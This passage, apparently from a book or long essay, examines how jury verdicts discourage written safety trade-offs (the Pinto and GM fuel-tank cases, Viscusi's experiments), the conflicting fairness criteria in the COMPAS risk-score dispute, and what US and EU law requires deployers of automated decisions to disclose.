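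General Motors had a similar document, a 1973 analysis in which an engineer named Edward Ivey estimated that preventing fatal fuel fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. He also valued each death at $200,000, and added that a human life is "really beyond value, subjectively". In 1999 a jury awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages to six people badly burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. The plaintiffs said that moving the fuel tank would have cost $8.59 per car. One juror complained that people were "just like numbers" to the company.

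Viscusi thinks the real mistake in both studies was the price they used for a life. Courts compensate a family mainly for lost income, which is much less than people will pay to avoid dying. He prefers the value of a statistical life, which economists infer from how much money people accept to take small risks of death. If workers demand $910 a year to face a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, the value of a statistical life is $9.1 million, the total that 10,000 of them receive for one expected death.

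His figures for General Motors show how much the price mattered. He assumes 55 deaths a year and 5 million new cars, so moving the tank was worth its cost if

value of a life × 55 / 5,000,000 > $8.59

which means any value above about $781,000. At $7 million, the figure Viscusi takes from the research of the time, the benefit was $77 per car. An outside reviewer who saw Ivey's $200,000 in 1973 could have pointed this out decades before the jury did. These cases are therefore also evidence for disclosure, because secrecy protected a bad calculation as well as the company.

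Viscusi tested whether juries would be more lenient toward a company that had made a good calculation. He gave almost 700 people eligible for jury service different versions of a story about a car company. The company could have prevented ten deaths by changing an electrical system, at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per car. It did not, and courts ordered it to pay the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants then decided whether to add punitive damages.

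| What the company had done | Wanted punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85% | $1 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $800,000 | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Analysis valuing a life at $3 million, as the government then did | No fewer | $10 million |
| Analysis by an engineer, which the company ignored | 89% | $3 million |
| Analysis, with an explanation of how such studies had made other parts of the car safer | 76% | $1 million |

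The design change cost $4 million for each life saved, which exceeded the government's threshold of $3 million. A company that used the government's figure and rejected the change on that basis still faced a median award ten times that of a company that had not calculated anything. Viscusi suggests that jurors took the company's figure as a starting point and felt they had to exceed it.

MacCoun, commenting on the first of these experiments in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, says the finding was to be expected after the controversy over the Pinto. But people may have been punishing the company for what it knew rather than for doing an analysis. In the version without an analysis, the company thought there might be some risk but did not expect it to be significant. In the versions with an analysis, it knew that people would die. Many people think that knowingly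 leaving a danger in place is worse than underestimating it, and jurors can hold that view without objecting to the analysis itself. To separate the two explanations, Viscusi would have needed a version in which the company knew about the ten deaths and decided without putting a price on them.

The company in the story also weighed money against lives, the kind of trade-off that made people angriest in the experiments by Tetlock and colleagues. Weighing delay and comfort against safety in a driverless car resembles that trade-off more than weighing a cyclist's risk against a passenger's does. A jury might be more forgiving of a document showing that engineers had struggled to divide risk fairly between two people. Nobody seems to have tested this, though changing Viscusi's story would be an easy way to do it.

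Professional judges might react differently too. In *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, Viscusi reports that state judges made fewer errors about risk than jurors and were less inclined to expect zero risk. Instructions may not be enough to bring jurors in line with judges, since Viscusi (2002) found mock jurors unwilling or unable to follow a set of model instructions on punitive damages.

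### What companies do when calculation is dangerous

If writing down a trade-off leads to large damage awards, companies may stop doing it. In 2014 General Motors paid a $35 million fine for failing to report faulty ignition switches linked to thirteen deaths. Viscusi found no mention of any safety study in the 315-page report of its internal investigation. The company told managers to avoid the word "defect". At meetings they practiced the "GM nod", in which everyone agreed that something should be done but knew nobody would do it.

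Viscusi thinks this culture was probably a response to the earlier lawsuits. His evidence is mostly the absence of recent analyses, which could have other causes, including managers' reluctance to spend money on safety. But these verdicts would give any company a motive to stay deliberately ignorant.

Makers of driverless cars cannot avoid the problem as easily, because a car has to be programmed somehow. If engineers write a planner like the one from Munich, its weights are a written calculation that a lawyer can show to a jury. They could instead train a model on human driving and let it learn lane positions without any stated weights. There may be good engineering reasons to do this, but fear of juries would also push companies to do it. The result would be the kind of responsibility gap that Danaher welcomes, but companies would be creating it to protect themselves in court rather than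 to spare anyone a tragic choice.

A learned model would not fully protect the company. If a court ordered access to the software, the injured cyclist's lawyers could have an expert test it in a simulation. The expert could move only the cyclist and measure how the car's position changes, just as an auditor could test the hospital's program.

### Legal protection for risk analyses

Viscusi's main proposal is a safe harbor that would protect companies that follow the federal government's procedures for analyzing regulations and use the Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life, $9.1 million when he wrote. If a safety feature failed that analysis, the company could use the analysis in its defense, but plaintiffs could not introduce it separately. If the feature passed and the company left it out anyway, the analysis would not be protected.

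This would remove much of the penalty for analyzing safety. It would also let the company decide whether the jury sees the analysis, so an injured person might never learn that someone had weighed her safety against a cost. And a company that expects protection only if its analysis reaches a certain result has a reason to choose assumptions that produce that result.

Viscusi suggests a stronger version for later that avoids some of these problems. Companies would file their analyses with the Department of Transportation, which could review and approve them, and a company that followed an approved analysis would have a defense against negligence claims. An official would then see the trade-off before anyone got hurt. If the department also published the analyses, cyclists could object to the car's lane position while the company could still change it.

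Viscusi would combine protection with larger penalties. At $9.1 million for each death, General Motors would have paid about $118 million for the thirteen deaths instead of $35 million. He argues that penalties should be higher still when a company can hide what it did, since it may never be caught. That would make concealment less attractive than it is now, when a company can pay less if it stays silent about a danger than if it records the danger honestly in a memo.

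Neither version covers driverless cars fully, because the value of a statistical life is a guide only to how much money to spend on preventing a death. It doesn't help decide how to divide risk between a passenger and a cyclist, whose lives have the same value. A safe harbor for driverless cars would need further conditions. For instance, a maker could receive protection only if it published its weights and the predicted risk to each group of road users, and if its accident records later roughly matched the predictions.

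It is unclear whether official approval would change jurors' minds. In Huang's experiment, a legal rule swayed people's moral judgments, but in Viscusi's, awards were larger when the company had used the government's figure for the value of a life. The company in Viscusi's scenario chose to use that figure, while the car in Huang's was subject to a legal duty, so a binding public standard might protect a company better than a voluntary calculation.

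Explaining the analysis also seems to help. When Viscusi's participants read what such studies had achieved, the median award fell back to the level for a company that had done no analysis. The share who wanted to punish the company at all fell from 85 to 76 percent, but only about 100 people read each version, so that drop may be due to chance. A company can offer such an explanation without waiting for a change in the law.

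## Fairness criteria that conflict in risk scores

Many American courts use a program called COMPAS to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica counted the program's mistakes separately for Black and white defendants and found that the mistakes fell more heavily on Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sells COMPAS, counted the mistakes differently and concluded that the program was fair. Both counts were roughly right. Because police rearrested the two groups at different rates, only a program that predicted perfectly could have fully satisfied both measures of fairness. A court that uses such a score therefore gives up one kind of fairness, even if nobody there knows it.

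### Two ways to count the same mistakes

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10. According to ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Broward County in Florida mainly uses the scores to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters obtained scores from 2013 and 2014 through a public records request and looked up which defendants the police arrested again within two years. They treated any score above 4 as "higher risk".

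| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, arrested again | 1,369 | 505 |
| Higher risk, not arrested again | 805 | 349 |
| Low risk, arrested again | 532 | 461 |
| Low risk, not arrested again | 990 | 1,139 |

The dispute concerns three percentages that anyone can calculate from this table:

- **False positive rate (FPR):** the share of people who did not reoffend whom the program nevertheless rated higher risk. It was 44.9 percent for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23.5 percent for white defendants (349 of 1,488).
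- **False negative rate (FNR):** the share of reoffenders whom the program rated low risk. It was 28.0 percent for Black defendants and 47.7 percent for white defendants.
- **Positive predictive value (PPV):** the share of people rated higher risk who did reoffend. It was 63.0 percent for Black defendants and 59.1 percent for white defendants.

ProPublica objected that the two error rates differed by race. Northpointe replied that a higher-risk rating meant nearly the same thing for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) calls ProPublica's standard "error rate balance" and Northpointe's "predictive parity."

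Calibration, a related standard, requires each score to correspond to the same reoffending rate in every group. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) reports that among defendants who scored 7, 60 percent of white defendants and 61 percent of Black defendants reoffended. A calibrated score can still fail predictive parity. If most of the people classed as higher-risk in one group score 9 and most of those in another score 5, the higher-risk people in the first group will reoffend more often.

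### Why the standards conflict

Chouldechova shows that the three percentages are tied together by the base rate p, the share of a group that reoffends. In a group of N people, pN reoffend, and the program flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. Those people make up a share PPV of everyone it flags, so the number of people it flags wrongly is

(1 − FNR)pN × (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of people who do not reoffend, gives

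FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, their false positive rates can match only if their base rates do.

Suppose a program has a PPV of 70 percent and an FNR of 40 percent in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the high-rate group, 500 people reoffend. The program flags 300 of them and about 129 of the 500 others, so the FPR is 25.7 percent. In the low-rate group, 200 people reoffend. The program flags 120 of them and about 51 of the 800 others, so the FPR is 6.4 percent.

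Chouldechova points out that designers can choose which of the three percentages to leave unequal. The table shows one way of making each choice.

| Left unequal | Group | PPV | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | High-rate | 70% | 25.7% | 40% |
| | Low-rate | 70% | 6.4% | 40% |
| FNR | High-rate | 70% | 6.4% | 85% |
| | Low-rate | 70% | 6.4% | 40% |
| PPV | High-rate | 70% | 25.7% | 40% |
| | Low-rate | 37% | 25.7% | 40% |

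If a court leaves the false negative rates unequal, the program misses 425 of the high-rate group's 500 reoffenders, up from 200. If it leaves the PPVs unequal in the way shown here, the program wrongly flags about 206 people in the low-rate group, up from 51, without helping anybody in the other group. A court could choose a less wasteful option, such as a higher cutoff for one group, but the example shows that two error rates can be equal and both bad.

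Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar theorem for scores that state a probability. They consider three conditions:

- In each group, 30 percent of the people who score 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. This is a stricter form of calibration than Chouldechova's, which requires only that a score mean the same in both groups.
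- Reoffenders have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold only if the program predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. A short calculation shows why. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate. If reoffenders average x and everyone else averages y, then

px + (1 − p)y = p, so y = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − x)

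Two groups with different base rates have different values of p/(1 − p), so the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both only if x = 1 and y = 0. The program then predicts perfectly, giving every reoffender a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

The theorem applies to people as well as programs. A judge who estimates risk by instinct faces the same conflict, but she records no scores, so nobody can show which kind of fairness she gave up. Judges were presumably making this trade-off before risk scores existed.

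### What each side left out

In a passage that ProPublica quotes, Northpointe called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups whose scores differ. The identity supports this claim, because 51 percent of the Black defendants and 39 percent of the white defendants were arrested again. But unequal error rates can still harm people, and Northpointe did not say how much.

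Chouldechova shows how the errors can turn into punishment. Suppose a court sentences everyone rated low risk to 6 months and everyone rated higher risk to 18. Among people who would not reoffend, Black defendants would serve longer on average by

(18 − 6) × (0.449 − 0.235) ≈ 2.6 months

Worse criminal records explain only part of this gap. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants before any adjustment, and still 1.72 times as high after adjustment for age, sex, earlier offenses and the seriousness of the charge.

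The company also said ProPublica's error rates were of "no practical use to a practitioner". This is partly right. A judge doesn't know who will reoffend, so she can use the PPV in an individual case but not the FPR. A county deciding whether to buy the program, though, can use both.

Northpointe's standard held for race but not for sex. According to ProPublica, 61.2 percent of men rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of women. A judge who assumed that "high risk" meant the same for both sexes would have overestimated how likely women with that rating were to reoffend. Northpointe sold a separate test for women, but Broward County did not use it.

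ProPublica didn't mention the trade-off that equal error rates would require. Chouldechova calculates that if the PPV for Black defendants had to match the 59 percent for white defendants, lowering the FPR for Black defendants to the white level would mean missing about 70 percent of Black reoffenders, compared with 28 percent under COMPAS. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica accepted that different arrest rates explained part of the pattern, but it didn't say which standard courts should give up.

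In the same reply, ProPublica wrote that the program had misclassified 45 percent of higher-risk Black defendants and 23 percent of higher-risk white defendants. Those figures are actually the percentages of defendants who did not reoffend but were rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37 percent of Black defendants and 41 percent of white defendants were not arrested again, so the error rate was higher for white defendants. The reporters who built the table confused two of its percentages, and a court that publishes only percentages should expect readers to do the same. Publishing the counts would let readers check which group each percentage describes.

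ProPublica's data also overstated how many defendants reoffended. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) finds that the two-year rate should have been 36.2 percent rather than 45.1 percent. The error inflates the PPV but hardly affects the FPR, which concerns only people who did not reoffend, or the FNR, which concerns only people who did. If ProPublica's overall error rates are right, the corrected figure implies that about 52 percent of defendants scored as higher-risk reoffended, compared with the 61 percent ProPublica reported.

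Both sides counted arrests because nobody can count crimes directly. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46 percent of violent crimes and 19.4 percent of property crimes. Suppose half the people in each of two groups reoffend, but police catch 80 percent of the reoffenders in one group and 60 percent in the other. The recorded base rates would be 40 and 30 percent. A program could meet every fairness standard when judged by actual crimes and still seem to violate some when judged by arrests. Nobody knows how much of the 12-point gap in Broward County comes from differences in how often police catch reoffenders.

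### What equal treatment costs in crime and in detention

Corbett-Davies and colleagues measure what a court gives up by meeting several fairness standards. They assume that the court wants to prevent violent crime but counts each detention as a harm equal to c violent crimes. If c is 0.3, detaining ten people who each have a 40 percent risk prevents four crimes on average and does harm equal to three, so the court should detain them. The best policy by this measure is to detain everyone whose risk exceeds c, whatever their race. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove that the best policy with equal detention rates or equal false positive rates across races generally needs a different cutoff for each race.

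They tested this on 3,377 of the Broward defendants, using their own model because it predicted slightly better than COMPAS. Each policy detained 30 percent of defendants. The table compares three fairness standards to a single cutoff. "Lower-risk" detainees are people whom the single cutoff would have released.

| Standard | Lower-risk people among detainees | Estimated rise in violent crime by released defendants |
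|---|---|---|
| Equal detention rates | 17% | 9% |
| Equal false positive rates | 14% | 7% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of prior convictions | 10% | 4% |

Equalizing false positive rates would mean detaining 42 lower-risk people for every 1,000 defendants and releasing 42 higher-risk people instead. By contrast, a single risk cutoff for all defendants would detain 40 percent of Black defendants and 18 percent of white defendants. Among those who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it would detain 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants.

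These figures probably make the choice look starker than it is, because a court can narrow the gap without closing it. The first swaps would involve people near the cutoff, whose risks are almost equal. Releasing someone with a 31 percent risk and detaining someone with a 29 percent risk adds only 0.02 expected crimes. Later swaps add more. Releasing someone with a 40 percent risk and detaining someone with a 20 percent risk, for example, adds 0.2. If the difference in risk grows steadily from one swap to the next, making half the swaps adds only a quarter of the extra crime. Violent crime would then rise by a little under 2 percent, compared with 7 percent for full equality.

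The estimates also hold the available policies fixed. Corbett-Davies and colleagues acknowledge that a county could offer released defendants social services, or replace detention with supervision. These are first-order decisions, like the decision to look for more organ donors. If a higher-risk rating led to a place in a drug treatment program, a false positive would take up a few of someone's afternoons, and the gap between the races would matter much less.

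### How nearly equal is equal enough

The impossibility theorems concern exact equality, which few people insist on in practice. Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, asked what becomes possible if designers accept small differences. They counted the combinations of PPV, FPR and FNR on a grid that satisfied the identity for two groups. With exact equality they found 3,640 combinations, all for groups with equal base rates. When they let each metric differ by up to 10 percentage points, they found 199,314. Even with a 5-point tolerance, there were many combinations as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points.

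Broward County's base rates differ by 12 points, so its defendants fall within this range. One set of figures that satisfies the identity and keeps every gap to 5 points is:

| | Black, COMPAS | Black, within 5 points | White, COMPAS | White, within 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPV | 63% | 64% | 59% | 59% |
| FPR | 45% | 30% | 23% | 25% |
| FNR | 28% | 50% | 48% | 45% |

On paper, this nearly removes the dispute between ProPublica and Northpointe. About 270 fewer Black defendants would be wrongly rated higher risk, but the program would miss about 420 more Black reoffenders. The figures for white defendants would hardly change. A better program might reach approximate equality while missing fewer reoffenders, but a county cannot learn from the identity whether anyone can build one.

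Bell and colleagues' experiments leave the same question open. They searched 16 prediction tasks from five real datasets for lists of people that met all three standards within a tolerance. To imitate a fallible program, they required 30 percent of each list to be mistakes. For predicting loan defaults in Taiwan, lists of any length could meet the standards for men and women within the tolerance. For a German exam taken by Ukrainian students, no list could meet them for rural and urban students, whose base rates were 27 and 9 percent. For a diabetes test in Bangladesh, where the base rates were 90 percent for women and 45 percent for men, only lists covering 5 to 10 percent of patients met them.

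The computer used the actual outcomes to assemble these lists, so the experiments show only that a fair list exists, not that a program could find it before anyone knows the outcomes. Better evidence comes from Rodolfa and others, whose work Bell and colleagues summarize. In four public policy problems, Rodolfa's team found models that equalized false negative rates without lowering the PPV. This is encouraging for services such as tutoring, where the worst mistake is to pass over someone who needs help. It is less relevant to jail decisions, where people also care about false positives.

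Approximate equality is harder to achieve between smaller groups. Bell and colleagues show that dividing people by both race and sex produces base-rate gaps at least as large as those found when dividing by race alone. A program could therefore treat Black and white defendants almost equally on average while treating young Black men very differently from older white women.

The size of the gap allowed between groups' false positive rates is also a moral choice. For the 1,795 Black defendants who did not reoffend, a gap of 5 percentage points amounts to about 90 people wrongly flagged as high risk. A county that announces "approximately equal" error rates should also state how many more people in one group it allows to be wrongly flagged.

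### Whether the conflict is tragic

If fairness doesn't require a criterion, giving it up sacrifices nothing important. According to Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023, *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*), the philosophers Hedden and Long defend a version of the view that fairness doesn't require equal error rates. Both describe cases in which the rates differ but nobody has grounds for complaint.

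An invented lottery has the same structure. Each ticket states its true chance of winning, either 80 or 20 percent, and a program predicts a win for everyone holding an 80 percent ticket. Room 1 contains 80 people with 80 percent tickets and 20 with 20 percent tickets, and Room 2 the reverse. On average, 32 people in Room 1 lose, and the program wrongly predicts a win for 16 of them, for an FPR of 50 percent. In Room 2, 68 people lose, and the program wrongly predicts a win for 4 of them, for an FPR of 6 percent. The FPRs differ even though the program reads every ticket correctly and would make the same prediction for a person in either room.

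Hedden's and Long's examples seem enough to show that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. Hertweck and colleagues reply that the groups in these examples have no causal influence on anything. Race, unlike the room a person is in, can affect where police patrol, whom they arrest and who finds work, and some of these facts go into a risk score. A gap in error rates may then be a sign that an earlier injustice has affected the score, but someone would have to investigate the arrests and the inputs to find out.

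Kleinberg and colleagues give a more direct reason to care about the gap. If people who won't reoffend get higher scores in one group than in another, those with the higher scores have done nothing to warrant them. The statistician Andrew Gelman told ProPublica that a score could be unbiased from the sentencing judge's point of view and biased from the defendant's. The defendant's complaint is serious when the score can keep her in jail, but equal error rates may not answer it. A defendant jailed for a crime she would never have committed is no better off if the court makes the same mistake about more people of another race.

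The most clearly tragic part of choosing a cutoff is the trade-off between people a court detains who would have done no harm and the future victims of people it releases. Most people refuse to treat liberty or safety from violence as ordinary goods, and no cutoff protects everyone. The fairness standards determine how the losses fall on different groups, so they are worth taking seriously even if none of them is an absolute requirement. But a court that equalized every rate would still owe something to the people it wrongly detained.

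A court that jails defendants to prevent crimes can never identify the ones who would not have committed any, because jailing them removes the chance to find out. A hospital, by contrast, can tell patient B that she ranked second and why. ProPublica could count false positives only because it left out defendants it could not follow for two years. If courts owe an acknowledgment to the defendants they jailed who would not have committed a crime, they can give it only by publishing a number for how many there are.

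### What a deployer should publish

Hertweck and colleagues argue that the technical details of a decision system often obscure the values behind it. They propose six questions that make those values explicit. A county might answer them for pretrial detention as follows.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| How do we measure what the decision-maker gains? | Violent crimes prevented, minus the cost of detention |
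| How do we measure what the people judged gain or lose? | Days of freedom |
| Which groups do we compare? | Black and white defendants |
| What gives people a claim to equal treatment? | That they would not commit a violent crime |
| What would a just distribution look like? | The worst-off group does as well as possible |
| How much of its own goal should the decision-maker give up? | At most a 2 percent rise in violent crime |

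Much of the COMPAS dispute comes down to which defendants have equal claims. ProPublica compared people who did not reoffend, which leads to equal false positive rates, while Northpointe compared people with the same rating, which leads to predictive parity. Both could calculate their figures correctly without realizing that they were answering different questions. Someone who thinks all defendants have the same claim, whatever their risk, will want equal detention rates.

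Asking which distribution is just rules out some bad trade-offs. In the earlier example, raising the low-rate group's FPR from 6.4 to 25.7 percent made the two groups' FPRs equal. A county that wants equality might count this as progress, but one that wants the worst-off group to do as well as possible would reject it because the high-rate group gained nothing.

For the last question, Hertweck and colleagues recommend comparing policies on a Pareto front, the set of policies for which no alternative does better on one goal without doing worse on the other. The county would plot violent crime against its measure of fairness for each policy, discard the policies that are not on the front, and choose among the rest.

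A short public notice could state the result. If a county had adopted the single cutoff that Corbett-Davies and colleagues tested, the notice might read:

> We apply the same risk threshold to everyone. Among people who would not commit a violent crime, this detains 32 percent of Black defendants and 14 percent of white defendants. Making these rates equal would raise violent crime by released defendants by an estimated 7 percent, and we have decided not to do so.

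The notice's four sentences give the standard the county chose, the one it gave up, the error rates for each group and the drawbacks of switching standards. The county should attach the full table of counts, explain that "violent crime" means an arrest, and include the figures for women and men. It should also state whether it considered supervision or other alternatives to detention. Fazelpour's objection to treating a model's trade-offs as society's applies here too, because the notice would describe the model's recommendations, and a judge who often overrules them may produce quite different results.

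Residents could use such a notice without understanding the program. Those who find an 18-point gap intolerable could ask the county to accept 2 percent more crime to narrow it, and those who think the county has struck the right balance could defend it with a figure. They could do neither if the county said only that its score was "validated and free of bias".

Auditors need more than the notice, because a score can pass a published test and still discriminate. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine an official who wants to release every white defendant. The county detains anyone with a risk above 30 percent, and 20 percent of defendants of each race reoffend. For Black defendants, the official uses criminal records to assign risks of 10, 20 or 40 percent. For white defendants, he ignores the records and assigns everyone 20 percent. In both groups, 20 percent of the people who score 20 percent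 reoffend, so his scores are calibrated, but he never detains a white defendant. A table of reoffending by score would not reveal the discrimination, so an auditor would have to check what information the official used for each group.

Error rates for a defendant's whole group won't help her much at a hearing. She can use her own score, the share of people with that score who reoffended, and the records behind the score, which she can correct if they are wrong. ProPublica found such errors when it matched scores to criminal records by name and date of birth. In a sample of 400, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong, partly because someone had entered a name or date of birth incorrectly.

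### Why deployers stay silent

Companies often cite trade secrets to withhold details of their risk scores. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of its formula, which includes education and whether a defendant has a job, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary. Trade secrecy may justify keeping the formula from competitors, but it doesn't justify withholding error rates, which the reporters calculated using only the scores and arrest records. They chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws. In a state with weaker laws, nobody outside the courts might have been able to count the same program's errors.

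The risk that defendants will game their scores doesn't justify hiding error rates either. Defendants answer some of COMPAS's 137 questions themselves, so a defendant who knew the formula might falsely claim to have a job. But knowing that the program has a false positive rate of 45 percent for people of her race would not help her change her score.

A more serious worry is that publishing rearrest rates by race will encourage prejudice. A reader who learns that police rearrested 51 percent of Black defendants and 39 percent of white defendants may draw a conclusion about Black people in general, although the figures cover only people already facing charges and may partly reflect where police patrol. This resembles the argument that choosing openly between patients can damage a commitment to people's equal worth. But if the figures were hidden, judges would still see higher risk scores for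 Black defendants, without an explanation. Publishing the rates with their limits seems more likely to protect that commitment, though I know of no experiment that has compared the two approaches.

The risk of lawsuits gives deployers their strongest motive for silence. A county that publishes unequal error rates gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue it for discriminating against Black defendants. If it equalizes the rates by using a different cutoff for each race, a white defendant who is detained can complain that a Black defendant with the same score went free. The theorems show that a county with unequal base rates and an imperfect program will violate some plausible standard whatever it does, so a careful lawyer might advise it not to calculate the rates.

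That advice would protect the county the way avoiding safety studies protected carmakers, and with similar harm. Without the table, the county could not discover that its program overestimated the danger from women, an error it could have corrected with a test it was able to buy. A safe harbor like the one Viscusi proposes for carmakers could reduce the incentive to stay ignorant, but a county seeking protection should have to show what the drawbacks of the alternatives would have been.

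## What the law requires deployers to disclose

American and European law often requires organizations to disclose something about an automated decision, but seldom to name the value they gave up in making it. Most of the rules call for a description of how the system works or a list of the facts that counted against someone. An organization can usually comply without mentioning a trade-off, although a good explanation sometimes reveals one.

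### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

The best-known American case concerns COMPAS, the program whose error rates ProPublica and Northpointe disputed. Wisconsin prosecutors accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales, and the judge cited these ratings, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record in ruling out probation. Loomis got six years in prison and five of supervision. The report that contained the scores included a warning from the Department of Corrections that they were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison.

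Loomis appealed, partly because he could not check the program's weights, which Northpointe treats as a trade secret. The state's supreme court rejected his appeal in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), written by Justice Ann Walsh Bradley. The vote was 7–0, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016). Bradley reasoned that Loomis could see everything the sentencing judge had seen, including his scores and a list of 21 questions and answers behind them, such as how often the police had arrested him. He could correct a wrong answer or argue that other facts made the scores misleading.

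This lets a defendant correct the inputs but not dispute the weights. The judge knows equally little, which does not help the defendant. An expert for Loomis testified that the court did not know which state's population COMPAS had compared him with.

Bradley did restrict how courts use the scores. A score may not be the deciding factor in whether someone can safely live in the community, and a report containing one must warn the judge that:

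- the company has kept the weights secret;
- nobody has yet validated the program on Wisconsin's population;
- some studies have raised questions about whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
- such programs need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

The warning about minority offenders comes closest to describing a trade-off, but a judge who reads it does not learn which standard of fairness COMPAS fails or what a court would give up to meet that standard.

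The sentencing judge later said that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores. If so, the scores were of little use to the court, and keeping their workings secret did Loomis little harm. A defendant whose sentence depends on a score has a much stronger claim to see how it works. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017, so it has not settled the question nationally.

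### The European right to an explanation

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

A company might try to avoid these duties by calculating a score and leaving the decision to its client. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, the score itself counts as a decision if the client "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The same reasoning might apply to a software company whose rankings a hospital nearly always follows.

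In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union settled more of what the company must explain. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting", and the score it showed her suggested very good credit. The Austrian court in her case saw clear signs that this information was false. Disclosing a weight evidently does little to help people who cannot tell whether the company applied it.

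An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it had assigned to each fact about CK, and a list of scores from the months before and after hers. The Court of Justice instead held that CK was entitled to an intelligible explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, and that a complex formula would not count as one. Telling her how far a change in her data would have changed the result might be enough.

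"Principles" could include the priority of one value over another, but the court did not say so. An explanation of what would have changed the result is also the kind that Loi and colleagues criticize for leaving out a model's value judgments. For a simple weighted score, though, two such explanations together reveal the trade-off. Suppose patient K scores 0.5 for both urgency and benefit, so her total is 0.5, and the organ goes to someone with 0.584. At w = 0.7, K would have tied with an urgency score of 0.62 or a benefit score of 0.78. She needed 0.12 more urgency or 0.28 more benefit, so

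w = 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.12) = 0.7

K can calculate how the hospital weighs its two aims if it tells her about both, but she learns nothing about the weighting if it tells her only about urgency. Courts could therefore make trade-offs explicit by requiring one such explanation for each aim, without ordering anyone to publish a formula. Even with a complex model, K would see which aim counted for more in her case.

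An older patient could receive a proper explanation of her score without learning that older patients generally rank low, because the court was concerned with how a company used one person's data. The right to an explanation may also change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that EU institutions were still negotiating amendments to the GDPR in the summer of 2026.

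### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act puts stricter duties on "high-risk" systems, including many of those used for public benefits, credit, health insurance, emergency triage and predicting reoffending. Under Article 86 of the Act, a person significantly harmed by a decision based on such a system's output can ask the deployer, the organization using the system, to explain the system's role and "the main elements of the decision taken". This right covers decisions made by a human using the system's output, so it would still apply if a doctor signed off on a system's ranking of patients.

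Where Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies, deployers must explain the "main elements of the decision." If urgency outweighed benefit, that seems to be a main element, but a deployer could read the phrase as requiring only a list of the facts it considered. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively, which favors disclosing the trade-off. An assessment published by AlgoSoc argues that the right may have little practical effect because the GDPR already provides a similar one. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not give people the same right.

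It is also unclear when people can start using the Article 86 right to an explanation. In July 2026 the EU adopted amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), those duties now begin on December 2, 2027 for systems in the listed fields, and on August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it appears to have applied since August 2, 2026, with most of the Act. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. Anyone who asks for an explanation before December 2027 may therefore face a dispute over whether the right applies yet.

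Two of the postponed duties would produce more information about trade-offs. The first, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 27*, would require public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that score people for credit or for life and health insurance to assess a system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. They would have to identify the groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms those groups risk, and send the results to a regulator. A hospital would have to consider whether its score puts older patients at risk. It would not have to state what it gained in exchange, so the assessment could describe a sacrifice as a risk to manage.

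The other duty falls on the provider, the company that develops the system. Under the amended Act, as printed in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the provider's technical documentation must record what the system is designed to optimize for, how much the different parameters matter, and any trade-offs in the technical solutions adopted to meet the Act's requirements. These trade-offs would include accepting lower accuracy for a model that people can interpret. The weight w, which reflects the choice between urgency and benefit, should appear in the record of what the system optimizes for rather than among these trade-offs. The list of required contents gives patients no right to read the documentation.

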